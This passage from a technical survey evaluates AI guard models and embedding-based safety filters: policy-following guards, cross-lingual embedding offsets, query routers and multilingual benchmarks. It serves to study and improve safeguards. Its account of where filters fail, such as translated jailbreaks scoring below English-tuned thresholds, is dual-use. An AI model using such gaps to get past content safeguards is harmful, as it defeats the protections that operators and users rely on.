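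Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma receive the policy as text, but that doesn't guarantee they use it. The work on Augmented Policy Training presented at ACL 2026 found that these models overfit the policies they were trained on, and it proposes perturbing the policies during training to counter this.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether guard models use the rules they receive. They took texts that violated a list of rules and deleted only the violated rules from the list, so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to read policies, changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

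With no rules, the three models classified nearly everything as safe. DynaGuard therefore depended on having some rules, but much less on which ones. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li, Zhao and Xiao shuffled the rules, although their order shouldn't matter. The reasoning Qwen model's accuracy stayed at about 77%.

They conclude that fine-tuning on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models differ in size. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning would be more convincing. Qwen3-4B's 64% may also make it look better than it is. Its F1 with the full rules was only 26.9%, so it missed most violations, and a model that never flagged a text can easily call it safe after the deletion. But neither point explains why DynaGuard kept flagging most texts that no longer broke any rule.

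Adding policies to the training data doesn't necessarily help with unfamiliar ones. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training a 0.6-billion-parameter guard on policies from one benchmark raised its score on that benchmark's test set from 64.8 to 70.3, but brought only minor gains on two other benchmarks.

Several developers therefore vary the policy while keeping the content fixed. *AdaGuard* (2026) changes a policy's permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions but leaves the recorded interaction as it was. It also shuffles the rules and adds relevant ones that nobody had broken. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), each of 1,908 training groups pairs one image with a policy that blocks it and another that allows it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times and is right exactly half the time, so it can't improve its accuracy by memorising which images are bad.

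The same design is a good test for a company about to change its policy. The company can collect texts on which the old and new policies disagree, run the guard with each policy, and count how often the verdict changes as it should. Ordinary accuracy is much less informative here, because if the policies disagree on 2% of texts, a guard whose verdicts don't change at all loses at most two percentage points.

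### A reasoning model that reads the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b. Both reason about how the developer's policy applies to a text before classifying it. The approach comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for one internal test and two public datasets. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. For the public datasets, the report gives F1.

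| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The fine-tuning helped, since both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they were made from on every test. The 46.3% counts only texts for which the model judged every policy correctly, so its accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right for 46.3% of texts. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies there were, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The split between missed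 violations and false alarms is also unknown.

For the public datasets, OpenAI used its own policies or a short prompt adapted from them, so these results don't show how the models handle another company's rules. *SafePyramid* tests this with 1,000 conversations, each with its own set of rules. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. In the easiest version, the rules are independent. The next version adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restates everything in an invented framework with unfamiliar concepts.

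| Rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Invented framework | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

The safeguard model almost never got the whole answer right once rules could override each other, but it did far better when it judged one rule at a time. So it could apply most of the rules individually, but it couldn't combine them correctly. Judging each rule separately takes about 29 judgments for a policy in the middle row. Someone also has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule, as the benchmark's developers did for this test.

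These scores understate how well a guard would do in a product that only needs to decide whether to block. The conversations break between five and seven rules on average, and a guard that found three of them would still block the conversation. Because the conversations break so many rules, the benchmark also gives little evidence of how often a guard would block conversations that break none. But some of the errors would matter in a product. Models, including GPT-5.5, sometimes matched a keyword to a rule without checking who had made the statement or whether the speaker was denying it. These errors resemble the false alarms Shire and Kim found on harmless prompts about security.

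The policies were also longer than is ideal for the models. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although policies of around 10,000 tokens can still give reasonable output. It also says that adding policies to one prompt lowers accuracy slightly, and advises developers to state which rule takes precedence and include borderline examples. The shop for teenagers would probably do better with a short policy on alcohol than with its whole rulebook.

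### What the flexibility costs

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. It also says that this reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation. A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may be better off training a classifier. A model that reads the policy is more useful when the rules change often or there are few labelled examples.

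The written reasoning is less useful for checking verdicts than it appears. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was given.

To save computation, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out texts that might be relevant to self-harm or biology, and its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, reviews only those. If the small classifier catches a share D₁ of the bad texts and the reasoning model catches a share D₂ of the bad texts it receives, the system catches D₁ × D₂. OpenAI therefore chooses small classifiers with high recall, but their recall has to stay high when they are moved to a new product. With IBM's original self-harm detector as the first stage, even a perfect reasoning model would have caught only 36% of the self-harm texts in the chatbot logs.

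A new policy can fail at the same point. If the teenagers' shop adds a rule about alcohol to the reasoning model's prompt but keeps a first filter trained on violence and self-harm, the filter will rarely send questions about wine to the reasoning model.

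## Embedding filters given queries in another language

When a shop opens in a new country, its filter has to work on queries in another language. A filter that works on vectors may not need any examples in that language, because multilingual embedding models give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. A developer could store unsafe prompts in English and compare Russian or Arabic queries with them directly. How well this works depends on how similar the vectors of translations are, and on whether all texts in a language share an offset that raises or lowers their scores.

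### How translations get similar vectors

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, used pairs of translations to train a model to score each sentence's true translation above other sentences. They then looked up the sentence in another language whose vector was nearest to that of each original sentence. Across 112 languages, this was the correct translation 83.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% for an earlier model.

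A filter with a fixed threshold needs more than this. The correct translation can be the nearest sentence whether its cosine similarity is 0.95 or 0.60, but a threshold of 0.66 separates those two values. A high similarity can also mislead, because some models put all their vectors in a narrow cone, where even unrelated sentences look similar. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, therefore calculate a cosine gap. If sᵢ is the vector of a sentence and tᵢ the vector of its translation, then for N sentences

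gap = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · tᵢ − (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ · tⱼ

The similarity gap is the average similarity of true translations minus the average over all pairs. Idris and colleagues fine-tuned models on one African language and tested them on another, 816 times. Within a given model and task, a larger gap correlated moderately with better results (average rank correlation 0.41). Between models the relationship could reverse, and the model with the largest average gap had the worst average results at recognising names.

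Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) also found, in *LionGuard 2*, that embedding translations close together doesn't guarantee good detection. Their moderation classifier, which the Singapore government uses, works on frozen embeddings. They trained it on English and Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and used almost no text purely in those three languages. With BGE-M3 embeddings, its F1 was only 51.0% on Tamil and 51.9% on Singlish. With an OpenAI embedding model, which placed translations no closer together, its F1 was 66.6% on Tamil and 88.1% on Singlish.

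### How an offset moves every score

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, measured the offset of a language as the average difference between the vectors of translated passages and those of the originals:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)

Each language's offset was estimated from 533,000 passages, and a multiple of it was subtracted from the embeddings of the documents in a search index. For the embedding model multilingual-e5-large (E5), this raised search quality from 0.633 to 0.737 on a scale from 0 to 1. For BGE-M3, the increase was only from 0.715 to 0.717, so BGE-M3 seems to have much smaller offsets. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) also reports that E5 strongly prefers documents in the language of the query.

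Offsets of this kind carry much of the information about which language a text is in. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) subtracted each language's average vector from its embeddings. In one of their tests, this reduced a language classifier's accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance level.

To see what an offset does to a filter, let x be the vector of an English query and x + v the vector of its Polish translation. The similarity to a stored English text c changes to

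(x + v) · c = x · c + v · c

if we ignore the small correction that brings x + v back to length 1. Suppose v · c is about −0.05 for every stored text. All Polish queries then score 0.05 lower than they would in English. Their order stays the same, so AUROC within Polish doesn't change, but the English threshold is now 0.05 too high.

Suppose also that harmless English queries score 0.50 on average and attacks 0.75, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.07. A threshold of 0.663 flags 1% of the harmless queries and 89% of the attacks. When the queries are in Polish, the same threshold flags about 0.1% of the harmless queries and 70% of the attacks.

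The effect on harmless queries reverses if the filter stores allowed questions and blocks any query too dissimilar to them. With the same spread of scores and a threshold that blocks 1% of legitimate English questions, an offset of −0.05 makes the filter block 5.4% of legitimate Polish ones.

The cosine gap can't show any of this, because adding v to every translation changes both averages in the formula by the same amount, and the changes cancel out. To detect it, a developer has to compare the scores of harmless queries in the two languages.

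### A filter with stored English prompts

Alanova and colleagues' filter scores a query by its highest similarity to any stored unsafe English prompt. The stored prompts come from the training half of the jayavibhav dataset, which Fomin also used. Alanova and colleagues tested the filter on a test set from the same dataset, on safeguard, which contains mostly templated attacks, and on JailbreakBench and Aegis, which contain more varied harmful requests. They translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, a smaller open model.

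The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each language and dataset. Each range spans the results for the two translation systems.

| Test set | Embedding model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | BGE-M3 | 25.6% | 20.1–21.1% | 21.6–22.8% | 22.2% |
| jayavibhav | E5 | 24.4% | 14.9–15.9% | 4.8–7.9% | 14.7–17.0% |
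| jayavibhav | Jina v3 | 12.4% | 7.0% | 9.9–10.1% | 8.8–9.0% |
| safeguard | BGE-M3 | 91.9% | 78.5–82.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 82.9–85.3% |
| safeguard | E5 | 95.2% | 81.6–82.3% | 74.8–76.8% | 82.3–82.8% |
| safeguard | Jina v3 | 93.8% | 79.3–85.6% | 85.5–91.3% | 85.5–88.6% |
| JailbreakBench | BGE-M3 | 23.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 14.0–18.0% |
| JailbreakBench | E5 | 15.0% | 5.0–10.0% | 7.0–9.0% | 6.0–10.0% |
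| JailbreakBench | Jina v3 | 19.0% | 11.0–16.0% | 10.0–13.0% | 6.0% |
| Aegis | BGE-M3 | 3.3% | 6.1–6.4% | 4.5–5.3% | 5.2–5.8% |
| Aegis | E5 | 3.9% | 2.9–6.4% | 1.7–2.0% | 5.0–6.1% |
| Aegis | Jina v3 | 3.8% | 6.6–7.3% | 5.7–6.0% | 3.9–6.5% |

The English column is a control that shows how the filter does when the language hasn't changed. With BGE-M3, translating the safeguard prompts lowered the score by 4 to 13 points. Moving from safeguard to Aegis in English lowered it by 89 points, and on Aegis the translated prompts scored slightly higher than the originals. Most of the difference between the good and bad results therefore comes from content.

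The translation system may also cause some of the loss from translation. On safeguard, BGE-M3 caught more of Google's translations than of M2M100's in all three languages. The Russian, Chinese and Arabic queries were all translated, so the results may not hold for queries written by native speakers.

The choice of embedding model matters more in some languages than in others. On jayavibhav, E5 nearly matched BGE-M3 in English but caught only 4.8 to 7.9% of the unsafe Chinese prompts. On Aegis, E5's AUROC fell from 0.635 in English to between 0.51 and 0.54 in Chinese, barely above chance. E5 must also place individual Chinese prompts less accurately relative to the stored English ones, because an offset common to all Chinese text would leave their ranking, and therefore the AUROC within Chinese, unchanged.

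Alanova and colleagues report two conflicting sets of AUROCs for BGE-M3 on the translated safeguard prompts, one from 0.85 to 0.88 and the other from 0.98 to 0.99. The higher set is more believable because, at one threshold, the filter caught 93.1% of the unsafe prompts in M2M100's Russian translation and flagged 4.6% of the harmless ones, which is impossible with an AUROC below 0.88.

### One threshold for every language

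Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for BGE-M3, so that a company doesn't need to identify each query's language. They describe it as tuned on English validation data to give a false-positive rate of about 1% on translated queries. That data came from jayavibhav, but by their own figures, the 1% threshold for English there is about 0.79. A threshold of 0.66 fits the translated safeguard prompts much better.

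The paper doesn't state the threshold behind the false-positive rates in its test of how many examples to store, but most of the rates fit a threshold of 0.66. The last two columns use the full set of stored prompts. The rate for the safeguard translations is an estimate from the 1% thresholds.

| Test set | 1% threshold, English | 1% threshold, translations | Harmless English flagged near 0.66 | Harmless translations flagged near 0.66 |
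|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 0.790 | 0.730–0.750 | 80.1% | 29.0–55.5% |
| safeguard | 0.679 | 0.656–0.667 | 1.8% | About 1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.806 | 0.743–0.779 | 55.0% | 32.0–46.0% |
| Aegis | 0.805 | 0.727–0.756 | 11.8% | 6.7–9.5% |

Translation lowered the 1% threshold on every dataset, by between 0.01 and 0.08. This drop is consistent with a negative offset and explains why the filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in translation than in English. Detection on jayavibhav also fell, from 98.1% in English to between 69.9% and 90.8% in translation. A company that tuned its threshold on English would probably get fewer complaints about blocked queries from its new market but miss more attacks there.

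The kind of text mattered more than the language, since the 1% threshold for English alone ranged from 0.679 to 0.806. On jayavibhav, the filter's main problem is false alarms, because even harmless English prompts resemble the stored examples. On Aegis, only 28.8% of unsafe English prompts score above the threshold, because most are unlike anything stored. Storing more examples might help on Aegis but could cause more false alarms on jayavibhav. When Alanova and colleagues stored their whole collection instead of a quarter of it, the false-positive rate on English jayavibhav prompts rose from 63.2% to 80.1%.

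A threshold set for one embedding model doesn't carry over to another either. With E5, the 1% threshold for English safeguard prompts is 0.874. E5 scores 98.2% of the harmless English prompts in Aegis above 0.80, so a threshold of 0.66 would block practically everything.

### A Japanese filter for export-control questions

A filter can also store examples of what it should let through. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi describe one they built for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country. The filter is meant to block unrelated queries before they reach an expensive language model.

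Rzepka and colleagues started with 86 relevant questions written by an expert and added 86 unrelated ones, all in Japanese. Their first method averages the vectors of the relevant questions and rejects a query if its similarity to that average is too low. They chose the threshold based on its accuracy on the 172 training questions. Their second method is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin.

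They then had 34 other unrelated queries translated into English and counted how many each filter refused.

| Embedding model | Average: refused | Average: wrongly accepted | SVM: refused | SVM: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 100% | 0 of 34 | 100% | 0 of 34 |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 79.4% | 7 of 34 | 97.1% | 1 of 34 |
| E5 (instruct version) | 100% | 0 of 34 | 97.1% | 1 of 34 |
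| BGE-M3 | 82.4% | 6 of 34 | 97.1% | 1 of 34 |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 100% | 0 of 34 | 100% | 0 of 34 |

Rzepka and colleagues take the perfect scores as evidence of transfer between languages. But they tested no English questions about export controls, so a filter that refuses every English query would also score 100%. This could be happening with Japanese BERT, which was trained only on Japanese text and may place all English far from the filter's Japanese examples. Translating the 86 relevant questions into English and counting how many the filter accepts would show whether it refuses relevant questions too. With only 34 unrelated queries, a filter that refused all of them could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 10%.

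An offset should affect the two methods differently. The weights of a linear SVM are a sum over the training vectors xᵢ,

w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, with Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0,

where yᵢ is +1 for a relevant question and −1 for an unrelated one, and training determines the aᵢ. Because the aᵢyᵢ add up to zero, anything that all the training vectors have in common cancels out of w, including a shared component for Japanese. The average of the relevant questions keeps this component. An English query lacks it and so loses similarity to the average, whatever its subject.

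The results loosely fit this account. In the search tests of Jang and colleagues, E5 had large offsets and BGE-M3 had small ones. The average refused every English query with E5 but let six through with BGE-M3. Rzepka and colleagues don't report how often each filter refused the same 34 queries in unaltered Japanese, though, so we can't tell how much the change of language contributed.

When they added export-control terms to unrelated Japanese queries, the average with BGE Gemma 2 kept refusing nearly all of them, while the SVM refused far fewer. They explain that the SVM's boundary depends on the gap between relevant and unrelated examples, while the average measures how far a query is from the core subject. But with three of the other four embedding models, the SVM refused more than the average at every number of added terms, so the average's advantage seems to come from one embedding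 model rather than from the method.

### Routing questions on law, finance and healthcare

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) compares embedding filters with other kinds. Its benchmark, GQR-Bench, tests routers, which are programs that send each query to the right specialist model or reject it. The routers are trained on English questions about law, finance and healthcare. The test adds seven datasets that they have never seen and should reject: three of toxic or hateful English text, one of hateful or offensive text in Danish, one of such text in Slovak, and two of ordinary English questions on other subjects.

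The table's second column gives the share of law, finance and healthcare questions that each router sent to the right place, and the next four columns give rejection rates. "All seven" is the plain average over the seven datasets.

| Router | Routed correctly | Danish | Slovak | English web questions | All seven | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 95.7% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 90.6% | 88.0% | 63 ms |
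| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 87.9% | 667 ms |
| WideMLP (word-based network) | 84.5% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 99.2% | 91.3% | 3.6 ms |
| fastText (word-based) | 95.8% | 74.8% | 83.1% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 0.09 ms |
| Word frequencies with XGBoost | 34.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 84.5% | 22 ms |
| BGE-small embeddings with SVM | 99.4% | 61.4% | 63.8% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 1.5 ms |
| MiniLM embeddings, similarity to examples | 90.0% | 39.5% | 20.3% | 96.7% | 42.5% | 35 ms |
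| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 99.9% | 25.8% | 30.9% | 7.3% | 19.8% | 3.5 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Can't route | 5.2% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 22.6% | 83 ms |

The prompted language models best balanced routing legitimate questions correctly with rejecting other queries, and WideMLP came close in a small fraction of the time. At its threshold of 0.99, WideMLP still failed to route 15.5% of legitimate questions correctly. Šléher and colleagues compared several thresholds, apparently on the test queries themselves, and 0.99 gave the best balance. At 0.75, WideMLP routed 93.7% of legitimate questions correctly but rejected only 57.5% of the Danish texts and 47.3% of the Slovak ones.

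The embedding routers handled legitimate questions well but also accepted many queries they should have rejected. Comparing a query with stored examples worked especially badly on toxic and foreign-language text. The SVM did better, routing 99.4% of legitimate questions correctly and rejecting an average of 71.2% of the other queries. Both used English embedding models, so the results don't show how well a multilingual model would work.

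Llama Guard's scores are low partly because a guard model should let ordinary web questions through. How often it wrongly rejects legitimate questions is unclear, because Šléher and colleagues report the same percentages for accepting those questions as for rejecting unrelated ones, probably by mistake.

All the Danish and Slovak texts in GQR-Bench come from collections of hateful or offensive language, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of language from that of content. Comparing them with the toxic English texts gives mixed results. WideMLP rejected 91.0 to 93.8% of the English texts and a smaller share of the Danish and Slovak ones, but fastText rejected 54.5 to 74.5% of the English texts and a larger share of the Danish and Slovak ones. The two language models did worst on 128 English questions about machine learning, of which they rejected fewer than half.

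The benchmark also treats a foreign language as a reason to reject a query. The word-frequency router with XGBoost rejected all the Danish texts, presumably because its vocabulary contained almost none of the words. It would probably reject a Danish patient's question about a prescription for the same reason. A company that wants Danish customers would have to add legitimate Danish questions to the test.

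### Training on translated prompts

If an embedding model places translations too far apart, further training can bring them closer together. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa encoder to give jailbreak prompts similar vectors, separate from those of harmless prompts. They tested the encoder on 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts, each in English and ten other languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili.

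After training on English alone, the detector caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks (10.6%), so it caught at most 12% of the non-English ones. After training on translations that a language model had checked for meaning and effect, it caught 97.3% and raised almost no false alarms. It did nearly as well with unchecked translations, catching 98.5% but raising more false alarms.

The improvement extended to languages missing from the training data. When Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the detector caught between 83.3% (Burmese) and 100% of the jailbreaks in that language. But all the prompts came from a single English dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would do as well on requests as varied as those in Aegis.

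## Guard models compared across languages

Jiang and colleagues repaired their detector by training it on translations, but they tested it on only 60 prompts per language. Researchers have tested guard models on much larger multilingual collections. Guard models don't need a prompt and its translations to have similar vectors, but their accuracy depends on how well the underlying language model handles a language and on which languages developers used to train the guard model to classify text as safe or unsafe.

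### The same conversations in 17 languages

The standard test is PolyGuardPrompts, which Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues published in 2025 along with their own guard model, PolyGuard. It contains the same conversations between users and chatbots in 17 languages. Most are translations from English, and each translation keeps the original's label. Prompts and answers have separate labels.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a guard model from Astroware AI that judges answers while the chatbot is still writing them. The multilingual version flags an answer once three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. They tested this version on 1,709 answers in each language, 16.6% of them harmful, and report both the harmful answers it missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

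| Language | False-positive rate | Harmful answers missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2% |

The guard must be worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in Hindi than in English, because both of its error rates are higher in Hindi. A badly placed threshold can't explain both increases, since lowering it for Hindi would catch more harmful answers but flag even more harmless ones. This differs from an embedding filter whose scores all move by the same offset, which still separates the two as well as before.

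The published rates imply that the guard missed 13 harmful answers in English and 63 in Hindi, and flagged 67 harmless ones in English and 182 in Hindi. False alarms therefore made up most of the additional errors in Hindi, which F1 alone would not show. F1 also depends on the share of texts that are harmful. If half the answers had been harmful, the same Hindi error rates would have given an F1 of about 82% instead of 64.2%, so F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

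### Guard models from different developers

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's guard model of the same name with models from other developers. The table gives F1 scores for judging users' prompts. RTP-LX is a collection of toxic text that includes Indonesian, which isn't one of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts.

| Guard model | Developer | PolyGuardPrompts: English | Arabic | All 17 | RTP-LX: English | Indonesian |
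|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | Alibaba | 89.8% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 78.7% |
| PolyGuard-7B | Kumar and colleagues | 88.9% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 80.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Alibaba | 88.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 87.2% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 88.8% | 52.8% | 74.7% | 88.8% | 42.1% |
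| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 74.4% | 58.2% | 62.4% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | Nvidia | 82.6% | 49.8% | 57.5% | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 56.6% | 40.5% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 58.6% |

A guard model's English score is a poor predictor of its score in other languages. WildGuard and PolyGuard score nearly the same in English, but in Arabic WildGuard's F1 falls by 36 points and PolyGuard's by 3.5. When classifying answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the highest average of the models compared, with 81.4% in English and 79.2% across all 17 languages.

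Lin and colleagues publish no false-positive or detection rates by language, and for eight of the 17 languages, including Hindi and Thai, they give only a single F1 averaged across all eight. Such an average can hide large differences between languages. HaloGuard averages 81.1% over the same eight, only six points below its English score, but scores just 64.2% on Hindi.

The size of the language gap can also depend on how strict the guard is. Qwen3Guard has a label for borderline texts, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On RTP-LX prompts, the 8B model in strict mode scored 86.1% in English and 84.8% over all languages. In loose mode, it scored 76.0% in English and only 48.9% overall. It apparently detected much of the toxic text in other languages but labelled it controversial instead of unsafe. A developer who tested only loose mode might conclude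 that the model could barely process those languages.

On RTP-LX answers, though, strict mode lowered the overall F1 from 87.1% to 78.9%. It can only add flags, so most of the added ones must have been false alarms.

Scores for the same guard also vary between testers. ShieldGemma-9B's F1 on PolyGuardPrompts answers is 46.8% in one report collected by Lenin and colleagues and 31.8% in another, while Lin and colleagues measured 41.0%. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the figures are 80.0% and 74.8%. The written policy each tester supplied may be part of the reason. Lin and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the standards they had used to label their training data. Scores for WildGuard, PolyGuard, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-8B varied by less than three points.

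### What more training languages can repair

Comparing WildGuard with PolyGuard comes close to testing the effect of multilingual training, because WildGuard was trained mainly on English and PolyGuard on 17 languages. PolyGuard also did better in at least one language outside those 17, scoring 80.2% in Indonesian to WildGuard's 42.1%. However, the two guards have different base models, and PolyGuard's may simply be better at Indonesian.

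Training on translated data isn't always enough to make a guard model accurate. Lenin and colleagues first trained their multilingual guard on 1,055,192 conversations from PolyGuardMix, PolyGuard's training collection. At that stage, it missed 31.7% of harmful answers and flagged 8.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 was 64.9%, compared with 66.8% for the smallest version of PolyGuard, which is similar in size.

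They then generated new training examples of the same kinds as the guard's mistakes, retrained the guard on them, and averaged the retrained model's weights with those of the original. The share of harmful answers missed fell to 7.5%, the false-positive rate fell to 6.1%, and F1 rose to 83.1%, five points above the best rival on the same labels, Qwen3Guard-4B. But the mistakes came from PolyGuardPrompts itself. Even if none of the new examples repeats a test text, the developers trained the guard to fix its errors on this test, so 83.1% is probably too optimistic for other text. The weak Hindi result is harder to dismiss because it remained despite this advantage.

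Lin and colleagues added translations of an English safety dataset into about 25 languages to their guard's training data. They also had a language model write explanations for the training examples, some of which begin by translating the text into English. In an experiment on part of the training data, having the guard explain its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered F1 on multilingual prompts from 76.3% to 74.2%. After further training that rewarded correct verdicts, explaining first gave an F1 of 79.3%. They left the explanation step out of the released model because it takes too long for live use.

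### African languages and local policies

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with African languages and labels that reflect the rules of particular countries, both of which PolyGuardPrompts lacks. It is based on questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond. Two other language models then wrote one dialogue that follows the rules and one that breaks them. In one example, a young Nigerian asks about becoming a pastor, and the rules forbid presenting the job as a way to get rich.

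Abdullahi and colleagues translated the rules and dialogues into ten African languages. They compared three conditions: everything in English, only the dialogue in an African language, and both the dialogue and the rules in that language. The table gives F1 for all eight guard models and four of the seven general language models.

| Model | Developer | All English | Dialogue translated | Both translated |
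|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard-8B | Nvidia | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Meta | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard-7B | Kumar and colleagues | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| CultureGuard-8B | Nvidia | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | University of Maryland and Capital One | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
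| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 8B (general) | Alibaba | 98.0% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | OpenAI | 94.2% | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (general) | Meta | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | DeepSeek | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

The largest loss, 43 points, was for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is given a written policy, although Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that guards with fixed safety categories lose the most. NeMoGuard, which has fixed categories, fits their conclusion, since it caught almost no violations after translation. Llama Guard 3 also has fixed categories but lost less than 13 points. When both parts were translated, the seven general models lost 24 points on average, about as much as the two English-trained guards with fixed categories, but the general models still scored much higher.

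Across all 15 models, translating the dialogue lowered F1 by about 17 points on average, and translating the policy as well lowered it by another five. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy kept in English. The experiment didn't test translating only the policy, so it can't show the effect of that change alone.

PolyGuard's scores are steady but too low to show that it is robust. Each question produced one dialogue that follows the rules and one that breaks them, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%. PolyGuard scored lower than that in every condition, including English. Its fixed categories probably don't fit these policies in any language.

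CultureGuard's F1 of 67.0% is almost exactly what a program that flags every dialogue would get. Abdullahi and colleagues report that it missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English, so extra false alarms must have lowered its F1. If dialogues that broke the rules and dialogues that followed them were about equally common, CultureGuard must have flagged roughly half or more of those that followed them. African customers would mostly find acceptable conversations blocked, rather than violations let through.

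Poor translation may account for some of these losses. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and scored the results automatically. In Igbo, the dialogues averaged 92 out of 100, but the policies averaged only 43. They discarded policy-dialogue pairs in which either part scored 70 or less, which left 98 of 388 pairs in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. They set that cut-off by having one native speaker in each of four languages check 20 pairs, then used it for the other languages without a similar check. The remaining African-language pairs also don't match the English test set, which is larger and combines examples from all the countries.

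### One policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested the effect of the policy's language separately. Its testers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered both versions of each question, for a total of 180 answers. Three guards then judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

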